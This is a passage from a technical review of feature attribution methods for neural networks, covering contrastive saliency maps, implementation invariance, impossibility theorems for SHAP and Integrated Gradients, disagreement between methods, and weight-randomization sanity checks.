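The test suits the method unusually well because Walter and colleagues used the four classes in the grid as the competitors. A user with an ordinary photograph has to guess which classes should compete. On everyday scenes from the MS-COCO dataset, the average gain was only 0.04, compared with 0.24 on the grids. When they restored pixels in order of importance, competition raised ResNet-50's results by 0.01 to 0.02. For a vision transformer, it lowered Grad-CAM's result from 0.54 to 0.51. Competition clearly helps separate objects of known classes, but there is much less evidence that it ranks pixels by their effect on the output.

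### Do the maps depend on the class?

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) measured how much an attribution map changes when it is computed for a different class. For each image, they compared the top 5% of pixels for the network's most probable class with those for its second most probable class. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. On images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, Grad-CAM failed on three of four networks. On ResNet-50, only two of the six methods passed.

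On the fourth network, DenseNet, every method appeared sensitive to the class, but this result depended on the layer used for the maps. The last convolutional layer had fewer than 20 active feature maps per class on average. When Williamson and colleagues instead used the final normalization layer, where nearly all feature maps were active, four of the six methods failed.

A bad method can easily pass this test, since random scores would overlap by only about 5%. Failing can also be reasonable, because the two most probable classes may be similar birds that the network tells apart by the same part of the body. The test is most useful for exposing maps that people wrongly present as reasons for choosing one class over another.

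Williamson and colleagues' method, CASE, removes the part of a class's gradient that points in the same direction as the average gradient of classes easily confused with it. CASE passed the test on all four networks. But deleting the pixels it highlighted didn't consistently lower the network's confidence more than deleting the pixels other methods highlighted. On VGG-19, two of the other methods lowered confidence significantly more. Williamson and colleagues suggest that shared features may affect confidence more than distinctive ones.

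Removing a shared direction also differs from subtracting logits. In the two-class example, it changes A's gradient from (2, 0, 5) to about (2, −0.96, 0.19), which is close to the gradient of the logit difference, (2, −1, 0). But if we first add $-5x_3$ to both logits, which changes no prediction, the result is (2, 0, 0). The method therefore reduces shared evidence but doesn't remove the ambiguity that Srinivas and Fleuret identified.

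HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, multiplies gradients by activations in each cell of the last feature maps. If the network's final layer is linear and has no bias, the cells' scores for a class add up to its logit. Adding the same arbitrary grid of numbers to every class's map leaves the predictions unchanged, so the maps can highlight any region. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) remove this ambiguity by subtracting one class's map from another's. The shared grid cancels, and the differences determine all the probabilities. A cell with a difference of 0 for every alternative class has no direct effect on the prediction. The matching patch of the image can still affect the prediction through nearby cells, because each cell can also draw on its surroundings.

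Setpal and Liu used these differences during training to penalize reliance on the background. On Waterbirds, a set of land and water bird photographs, accuracy on birds in unfamiliar surroundings rose from 41.7% to 73.3%, while accuracy in familiar surroundings fell from 98.7% to 94.4%. On ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 75.8%. The Waterbirds gain is little evidence of the value of subtracting maps, since Setpal and Liu note that ordinary HiResCAMs are already contrastive there, with only two classes. The method also needs outlines of the objects during training and doesn't extend naturally to vision transformers.

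In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) avoid the shared shift differently. They keep the original classifier for predictions but compute the maps from a second output layer, trained to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. To test the maps, they masked images with them and measured the loss of confidence. With class activation maps for ResNet-50, the average loss on bird photographs fell from 44% to 14%, but with the older VGG-16, it rose from 31% to 44% on car photographs. Even where the maps improve, they describe the new output layer, which may use different evidence from the layer that made the prediction.

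### Contrasting a wrong word with the right one

Errors provide a natural contrast because the user knows which answer the model should have given. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), Tan, Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to language models. For each error, they subtracted the logit of a correct alternative token from that of the wrong token, then used AttnLRP to attribute the difference to the prompt. A positive score means that a prompt token pushed the model toward the error.

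One study examined 926 errors, mostly by small Qwen3 models, on four benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, programming and tasks for AI agents. The agent prompts averaged more than 12,000 tokens. Input scores revealed a recognizable pattern in most errors on every benchmark except mathematics, where more of the errors remained unexplained. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant token, such as the word "commas" in one model's instructions.

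On average, masking about two high-scoring tokens was enough to stop the model from preferring the wrong token. This suggests that the scores help identify what caused the preference, but a model that avoids one wrong token may still fail the task.

When the input scores were uninformative, Tan and colleagues traced relevance through the layers. In one example, the wrong token "First" gathered more relevance than the correct token between layers 18 and 24, which the prompt scores had not shown. Some errors, especially in mathematics, still remained unexplained. Choosing the right contrast removes evidence that both answers share, but scores on tokens or layers may still not identify the cause.

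### Different networks that compute the same function

Two networks can also produce the same outputs for every input, including the same logits, through different internal steps. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) argued that such networks should get the same feature scores, a requirement that became the implementation invariance axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by noting that assigning credit for an output to the inputs does not refer to how the network is built. But the axiom depends on what counts as the output. Adding $g$ to every logit changes the function if the outputs are logits, but not if they are probabilities.

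Gradients, and therefore Integrated Gradients, satisfy the axiom because the chain rule gives the same slope however we divide a function into steps. LRP has no such guarantee. Suppose two networks have inputs that are never negative, such as pixel brightness:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 100x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(100x_2)$$

Both networks always output $x_1$. At the input (1, 1), the hidden units of the second network have activations of 101 and 100, and the output is their difference, 1. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ ignores the second unit's negative contribution, so it passes all the relevance to the first unit, which gets 100 of its activation of 101 from $x_2$.

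| Method | Scores in the first network | Scores in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| LRP, epsilon rule with tiny $\varepsilon$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| LRP, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ | (1, 0) | (0.01, 0.99) |

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses the same kind of cancellation in an image network. Adding pairs of neurons whose contributions cancel leaves the outputs unchanged but moves nearly all the LRP scores to image regions that cannot affect the output.

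Someone who wants to know why a loan model rejected an application should prefer a method that satisfies implementation invariance, the axiom that two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same attributions. Engineers often merge layers to make a trained network faster, and if the merge leaves every decision the same, the applicant's explanation shouldn't change either. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) argues similarly that without the axiom, scores may reflect unimportant details of the model's structure instead of its decisions. Yang and colleagues excluded LRP and DeepLIFT from their benchmark, partly because both methods violate it.

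For someone studying the network's internal steps, those details are the subject. DeepLIFT gives an example in which they make a meaningful difference. Consider two ways to limit a sum to 1, again with inputs that are never negative:

$$f = \min(x_1 + x_2,\, 1), \qquad f = \min\big(\min(x_1, 1) + x_2,\, 1\big)$$

The two networks compute the same function, but the second limits $x_1$ before adding $x_2$. At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives scores of 0.75 and 0.25 in the first network and 0.5 each in the second. The equal scores reflect the second network's internal computation, which reduces the 3 to 1 before adding the inputs. Integrated Gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25 for both networks, so its input scores can't show which procedure a network uses.

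A method can depend on a network's implementation without describing that implementation well. In the LRP example, a full account of the second network would give $x_2$ a contribution of 100 through one hidden unit and −100 through the other. The score of 0.99 reflects only the positive route and leaves out the negative one that cancels it. To study these intermediate steps, researchers can score the hidden units, as they do when looking for circuits. This is possible even with a method whose input scores are implementation invariant. Integrated Gradients, for example, can give two networks the same input scores but different hidden-unit scores.

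## What theory says can be inferred from a score

People often use an importance score to predict what would happen if a feature changed. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a model's diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores are not guaranteed to answer such questions better than random guessing. As an example of this use, they cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

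### One score, opposite slopes

For a model with a single feature $t$, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, any method that satisfies completeness must attribute the whole difference $f(1) - f(0)$ to $t$. The table shows four functions made of straight pieces that meet at $t = 0.5$ and continue in the same direction past the input.

| Function | $f(0)$ | $f(0.5)$ | $f(1)$ | Score | Slope at the input |
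|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, $f(t) = t$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Climbs, then falls | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Falls, then climbs | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Climbs steeply, then gently | −4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The straight line and the function that climbs and then falls have the same score, but a small increase in $t$ raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. The remaining two functions behave exactly like the straight line around the input, but their scores are −1 and 5. The score depends on the output at the baseline, which can be far from the region the user is asking about.

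### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose the user wants to decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases within some distance of its current value. A test is any rule that takes the scores $a_f$ for a model $f$ and returns a probability $h(a_f)$ of answering "falls". If $\mathcal{F}_0$ contains the possible models whose output rises and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those whose output falls, then

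$$\text{specificity} = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[1 - h(a_f)\big], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(a_f)$$

Specificity is the chance of a right answer for whichever rising model the rule handles worst, and sensitivity is the same for falling models. Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both. Always answering "falls" gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Every such guess gives a total of 1, and the theorem shows that a test based on the scores can't do better:

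$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

This holds for every attribution method that satisfies completeness and weak linearity. Weak linearity requires that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP satisfy both. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but did not prove one.

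The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the neighborhood the user is asking about. The set of possible models must contain functions that behave in either of the two ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this second condition because they can represent any continuous piecewise linear function. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, which don't meet it.

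The proof uses the same idea as the table. It fixes any behavior near the input, then changes the function outside that neighborhood until the average output over the baseline produces the desired score. This gives a rising model and a falling model that both have a score of 0. A test based on scores must return "falls" with the same probability $q$ for both, so its specificity is at most $1 - q$ and its sensitivity is at most $q$.

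The natural rule, which reads a positive score as "rises" and a negative one as "falls", has a worse guarantee than a coin flip. It is wrong both for the function that rises and then falls and for the one that falls and then rises, so its guaranteed specificity and sensitivity are both 0.

### What the theorem does not show

These are worst-case guarantees. A single model can reduce a rule's specificity to 0, even if the rule works for 99% of the networks people train. The theorem therefore doesn't show that scores are usually wrong.

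Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the score and the slope have opposite signs for the simple functions $f(t) = at^n - t$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose $n$ is 2, the input is 1, and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The score is then $0.36a - 1$ and the slope at the input is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time. More generally, the signs differ in at least a quarter of cases if the baseline values average 0 and their $n$th powers average between 1/2 and 1. Failures therefore also occur outside contrived functions, although these random polynomials are not trained networks.

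The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which doesn't satisfy completeness. The gradient gives the right answer for an infinitesimal change by definition. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can also perfectly separate models that respond to a feature from models that barely do, if the change is small enough. But no single distance is small enough for all models, because a function can be flat at the input and climb steeply just beyond it.

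The theorem also doesn't imply that attribution methods must disagree. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement unavoidable. But SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the theorem's two requirements, and the proof constructs models for which all complete and linear methods give the same score. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* also argues that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

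*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" here means that the ranking includes all the features, not that the scores add up. For example, when data include height in both centimeters and inches, two equally accurate models may each rely on a different column, so a ranking that is faithful to one model is wrong for the other. A ranking that stays the same for both models can avoid this only by leaving the two columns unranked.

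### Tests on trained networks

To see whether training makes the scores more useful than the theorem guarantees, Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five datasets of tables and three of images. They trained ten networks per dataset and computed scores for 20 test examples. For each feature, they ran the network on 20 copies of the example in which that feature moved up or down by as much as 10% of its range. This gave them the true answers to two questions:

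- **Direction.** Does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it?
- **Sensitivity to the feature.** Does moving the feature change the output more than 80% of comparable changes do?

They tried to answer the first question from the signed score and the second from its size, using 40 cutoffs for each. They plotted correct detections against false alarms and gave no summary numbers. Nearly all the curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to what random guessing would produce. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

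Part of the poor result on direction may come from the cutoff rule. Suppose a linear model has a slope of 2 and the feature is 1 below its baseline. Its score is −2, although raising the feature would increase the output. Dividing the score by the feature's value minus its baseline would recover the slope, but the experiment used the undivided score. The sign reversal would also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with each feature's average as the baseline than with its minimum, since no feature can be below its minimum. The experiment is still a fair test of a common practice, because Bilodeau and colleagues took the rule from published applications.

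### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead changing the input, running the model again and looking at the result. Suppose a model's output can never change by more than its inputs do, and a user wants to know whether raising one feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by at least 0.01. Running the model at three evenly spaced values in that range is enough to distinguish a model whose output changes that much from one that ignores the feature.

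The number of points to check grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, the same grid has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ points. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 random points would detect the change more than 90% of the time, although their formula is too optimistic for changes that occur only in a corner of the range. They regard this brute-force search as a starting point for faster methods designed for a stated task.

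Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka Attribution, which learns which components to keep, because the method satisfies neither completeness nor linearity. More importantly, the user chooses the loss that training minimizes, so the scores are optimized for the user's purpose. This is a good argument, but only for the chosen task. Scores trained to find components that preserve an answer may not predict how the answer would respond to a small change in one of those components.

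### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more broadly how much an explanation reveals about a model beyond its prediction. They start with all the functions the model could be, keep those that give the observed prediction, and then keep only those that also give the observed explanation. They call an explanation informative if this last step reduces the set's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

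By this standard, even a correct gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. The slope at one point rules out many functions, but the rest can take almost any value a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small. Similarly, SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the tree must be shallow.

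Günther and colleagues conclude that a developer should either disclose such properties of the model or show that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. They doubt that current explanations could, without this information, satisfy the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Training may well favor smoother functions than the theory allows for, but an applicant who receives only a list of scores can't check whether it did.

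### How much methods disagree

Different methods often give conflicting answers for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. All but one thought the scores weren't comparable across methods. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which signs.

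Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets. One dataset contained seven facts and a reoffending-risk label for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the seven facts for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the exact rank of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

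For photographs, the average rank correlation between methods ranged from 0.90 for LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of similar pixels, to 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gap is due to the methods and how much to the size of the features.

The data scientists had no reliable way to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses in a second study, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said they did not know what to do.

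### Different neighborhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain much of this disagreement by treating an explanation as a simple model $g$, usually linear, that imitates the network around the input. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is a distribution of points in some neighborhood and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the two models, the explanation is

$$g^* = \arg\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{Z}}\big[\ell(f, g, x')\big]$$

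They show that eight methods fit this formula. The table gives each method's neighborhood, with a baseline of zero. C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise to features instead of deleting them.

| Method | Points in the neighborhood | What the simple model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the input with vanishingly small noise | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | the input with larger noise | slopes |
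| C-LIME | the input with larger noise | outputs |
| Gradient times input | copies scaled down very slightly | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | copies scaled by anything from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| LIME | copies with features deleted, mostly a few | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | copies with features deleted, using Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | copies that isolate one feature at a time | outputs |

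For the function that climbs to 1.5 and then falls to 1, the gradient gives the line that fits best around the input, which has a slope of −1. Integrated Gradients gives the line that fits best along the whole path, which has a slope of 1, the average of 3 on the first half and −1 on the second.

No straight line can fit this function everywhere. The best one, $g(t) = t + 0.5$, is off by 0.5 at $t = 0$, $0.5$ and $1$. The line that fits perfectly near the input, $g(t) = 2 - t$, is off by 2 at the baseline. Han and colleagues generalize this in a "no free lunch" theorem, which says that however well an explanation fits one neighborhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as large as the best simple model's largest error over all inputs. If the network is as simple as the explanation, the best simple model has zero error and the theorem imposes no limit.

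This account matches several patterns that Krishna and colleagues found. On tabular data, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a nearly linear model whose slopes vary less from one neighborhood to another.

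It also implies that two conflicting maps can both be accurate if the methods approximate the network over different neighborhoods. This undermines the common inference, made by Deng and colleagues, that when methods' maps differ, some of the methods are unfaithful. That inference assumes that only one attribution can be faithful. Even in the linear investment model, exact slopes and exact contributions gave opposite rankings.

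Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods by checking whether they explain a linear model by returning its own weights. Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this for continuous data, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the input. As a general standard, this favors sensitivity over contribution, but an investor who wants to know where the final 115,000 dollars came from needs each weight multiplied by its input.

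The choice of neighborhood also affects how methods perform in tests. Han and colleagues explained a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method scored lowest. If a method is good, this should barely change the prediction. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise, gradients and SmoothGrad did best. A test can therefore favor a method by changing inputs the same way the method does, which is one reason measures of faithfulness disagree.

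The framework doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT, which don't fit the formula, so a different neighborhood can't explain why their scores differ from those of other methods. Some disagreement also comes from poor approximation. When Arora and colleagues compared rankings of language model components, the weaker gradient methods disagreed with Matryoshka Attribution on MLP blocks but not on attention heads. Exact patching agreed with Matryoshka Attribution on the MLP blocks. Attribution patching had the same weakness with MLP outputs in GPT-2 Small.

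## Randomization tests: do the scores depend on the trained model?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested each method separately by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and checking whether the map changed. A network stores what it learns in its weights, so if a method gives the same map for both networks, that map can't explain anything the trained network learned. Comparing maps from different methods doesn't reveal which methods are bad, because two methods can disagree and both be accurate.

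They illustrated the danger with an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, yet its output for a photograph outlines the object and closely resembles the maps from some attribution methods. Someone who expects the network to rely on the object could easily mistake that outline for an explanation.

### Randomizing weights and labels

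In cascading randomization, the tester replaces the trained weights with random numbers one layer at a time, working backward from the last layer until no trained weights remain, and computes a new map at each step. In independent randomization, the tester randomizes a single layer at a time and keeps the others as trained. Adebayo and colleagues used the image classifier Inception v3 and smaller networks for pictures of digits and clothing, and they randomized Inception v3 in 17 steps.

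In their other test, the tester shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labeled 7, and trains a new network until it predicts the shuffled labels of more than 95% of the training images. The network can do this only by memorizing the training examples, and it does no better than chance on new images. If its maps match those of a normally trained network, the maps can't reflect the real relationship between images and labels.

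Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues used four:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Signed rank correlation | the order of the scores from most negative to most positive |
| Absolute rank correlation | the order of the scores by size, ignoring their signs |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | the means, variances and covariance of the scores in small patches |
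| HOG correlation | the directions of the edges in the two maps |

As a check, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and all four measures came out at about 0.

### Which methods passed

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map whatever the weights. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the Guided Backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable from those for a copy with entirely random weights. Shuffling the labels changed this method's maps of digits, but the new maps still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

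Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Several steps into the randomization of Inception v3, their maps still showed the bird from the original photograph, and absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG correlation all indicated that the maps resembled those of the trained model. The signed rank correlation, however, fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, which means the signed scores ranked the pixels in unrelated orders even though the maps looked alike.

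### Why the picture stays visible

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the pixel's brightness, and randomizing the network changes only the slopes. Consider three pixels with made-up slopes:

| Brightness | Slope, trained network | Slope, random network | Score, trained network | Score, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | −1 | 1.8 | −0.9 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

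The scores have the same order by absolute value in both networks but the reverse order when signs are included, so the absolute rank correlation is 1 and the signed one is −1. Over many sets of random slopes, the signed correlation averages zero, while the absolute one stays positive because bright pixels tend to get large scores.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended Integrated Gradients on these grounds in *A Note About*, which responded to an early version of the study. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores 0 in any network, and nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black. These shared zeros alone bring the absolute rank correlation close to 1. When they excluded the zeros, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized. Unrelated maps would correlate about as strongly, since multiplying the same digit by two sets of random numbers gave an average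 correlation of 0.42.

Completeness also distinguishes the two networks. As the weights become random, the output for the original class drops and the scores add up to nearly 0. The usual maps don't show this because the software rescales each one to the full range of brightness. The defense supports the scores of Integrated Gradients but not the usual way of displaying them, which Sundararajan and Taly agree needs more work.

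Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, confirmed the role of the multiplication by leaving it out, so Integrated Gradients returned only the average slopes. For Inception, these maps looked random from the third step onward, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half that of the usual version. For a BERT model that classified film reviews, the maps from both versions changed completely. BERT receives each token as a long list of numbers, and adding up the scores for those numbers lets positive and negative values cancel, so little of the input's own pattern remains.

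The architecture can also produce outlines without any multiplication by the input. A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so the pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge. Suppose an image is a long row of dark pixels (0) followed by bright ones (1), and the network's output is the sum of units that each compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - x_{i+1})$. Away from the ends of the row, the output's slope with respect to each pixel is 0 for dark pixels, 2 for the first bright pixel and 1 for the other bright pixels. The pixel at the edge gets the highest score although the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues found the same behavior in a one-layer network with a random filter and suggested that a similar principle may apply to deeper networks.

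### Similarity measures that disagree

SSIM can reward a method for being noisy. It multiplies a factor that compares the average scores of two patches by a factor that compares their patterns. For patches $P$ and $Q$ and a constant $c$, the factor for the patterns is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(P, Q) + c}{\mathrm{var}(P) + \mathrm{var}(Q) + c}$$

Noise has a covariance of about 0 with everything, so this factor is very small. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, conclude that the test can't separate the effect of the random weights from the amount of noise in a method's maps. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage over Grad-CAM's smooth maps. In the SSIM results from Adebayo and colleagues, Grad-CAM stayed near the top with the two methods that failed.

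Other measures can conflict just as much. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of an image classifier to test SplitLRP, a variant of LRP. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomized a whole image transformer that produces its own importance map. The table compares the results for these maps with those for Integrated Gradients on digits.

| Maps | Measure that found little change | Measure that found a large change |
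|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, digits | absolute rank correlation, nearly 1 | signed rank correlation, about 0 |
| SplitLRP | rank correlation, about 1.00 | SSIM, 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Built-in map of the transformer | cosine similarity, 0.963 | overlap of the top 10% of patches, 0.109 (chance is 0.10) |

Cosine similarity alone is unreliable here because it can be high for smooth, non-negative maps that rank features differently. For example, the maps (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1) rank the two features in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.995.

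Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried two repairs. One was to average each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps. This greatly raised the SSIM of gradient maps but barely changed it for Guided Backpropagation. The largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on the VGG-16 classifier, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the gap.

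The other repair doesn't compare maps directly. It measures the entropy $\xi$ of the scores, which is higher when they spread more evenly over a set of bins, and calculates how much it rises when all the weights become random:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random}) - \xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}$$

By this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method came first on every task, and in some settings random scores narrowly beat LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. The measure assumes that a faithful map becomes more disordered when the network does. A map that is already noisy has less room to become more disordered, so noise may now count against the gradient instead of in its favor.

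### How much should a map change?

Cascading randomization starts at the output and leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. Binder and colleagues point out that if those layers don't respond to part of an image, such as the surface of a lake, the random layers on top of them can't respond to it either. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If two units have activations of 10 and 1, and each is multiplied by a random weight, the weaker unit makes the larger contribution to the next layer only about 6% of the time.

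Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In one such network, ResNet-34, randomizing a single layer left the class logits correlated with their original values, so a faithful attribution map should also keep some of its original structure.

*FedXCrop* (2026) tested attribution maps for a classifier of crop diseases. When only the final classifier layer was randomized, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.75 for SmoothGrad and 0.39 for Grad-CAM, which *FedXCrop* counts as a partial failure for SmoothGrad. When the whole network was randomized, the correlations were much closer, at 0.26 and 0.18. SmoothGrad's 0.75 may therefore reflect the layers that were still trained.

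*Playing the network backward* (2026) bases its main comparison on full randomization and drops SSIM. Full randomization avoids the problem of leftover trained layers, but the output of a fully random network can stop changing with the input. In such cases, LIME and KernelSHAP gave constant maps, which the study assigned a similarity of 0 by convention.

The objection about leftover layers doesn't apply to Guided Backpropagation in the X-ray example, where no trained weights remained. Its results do vary between networks, though. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, scored by eye how much the maps for three networks changed. Guided Backpropagation got 7 points on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN, while Integrated Gradients got 7, 5 and 5. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation clips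 nothing there and works like the plain gradient. The scores are subjective and come from only 15 detections.

### Tasks on which Guided Backpropagation passes

When an image contains only a digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps could then be correct for both networks, so the similarity would not be evidence against the method. They designed tasks in which a trained network has to rely on something that a random network has no particular tendency to use.

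One task deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognize the damaged images. Another added shapes to the digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. The redesigned test also combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of the two determine the label. On all these tasks, the Guided Backpropagation maps for trained networks looked clearly different from those for random ones. When an image contained several objects, the maps for trained networks highlighted the one that determined the label. The plain gradient passed too, so the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

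Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, and their result doesn't overturn the original one. Guided Backpropagation depends on the weights enough to pick out one of two objects. On an ordinary photograph of a single object, it can still produce much the same map for a random network as for a trained one, and the user can't tell this from the map alone.

### Random networks as a comparison group

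*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the test into a statistical one by comparing a trained network with many random ones. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found significant brain activity because it didn't correct for the number of tests. If $T$ measures how well an explanation fits its network, and $B$ is the number of random networks, the p-value is

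$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T \ge T_{\text{trained}}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, none of which reaches the trained network's value, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applied this to probes that predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer beat random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random versions of BERT. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. In many settings, autoencoders for random transformers reconstructed activations about as well as those for trained transformers, and their features got similar interpretability scores.

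For attribution, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that the test statistic $T$ could be the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of interventions. But a perfectly accurate method would reach a correlation of 1 on random networks too, so its p-value would be 1. Comparing against random networks can show that a finding is specific to the trained network, but it can't rank methods by accuracy.

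### What passing rules out

Binder and colleagues recommend using weight randomization only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map at all. All the methods that Hedström and colleagues tried, including Guided Backpropagation, passed by that standard because every map changed to some degree. Designers can also modify a method to pass, as Gupta and Arora did for gradient times input and LRP by making classes compete for each pixel.

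*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the test as a measure of fidelity. This overstates what passing shows, since Sarpong and Commey are right to call it necessary but not sufficient. *GeoXplain* (2026) reports that its maps for a weather model passed, but similarly cautions that their dependence on the learned weights doesn't establish that they are scientifically valid.

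A method that passes a randomization test must depend on the network's weights, but it can still be wrong. For example, a method that reversed the sign of every gradient would have exactly the same rank correlations between trained and random networks as the gradient. It would pass whenever the gradient did, but would give the wrong direction for every pixel with a non-zero gradient.

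## Deletion and retraining tests of faithfulness

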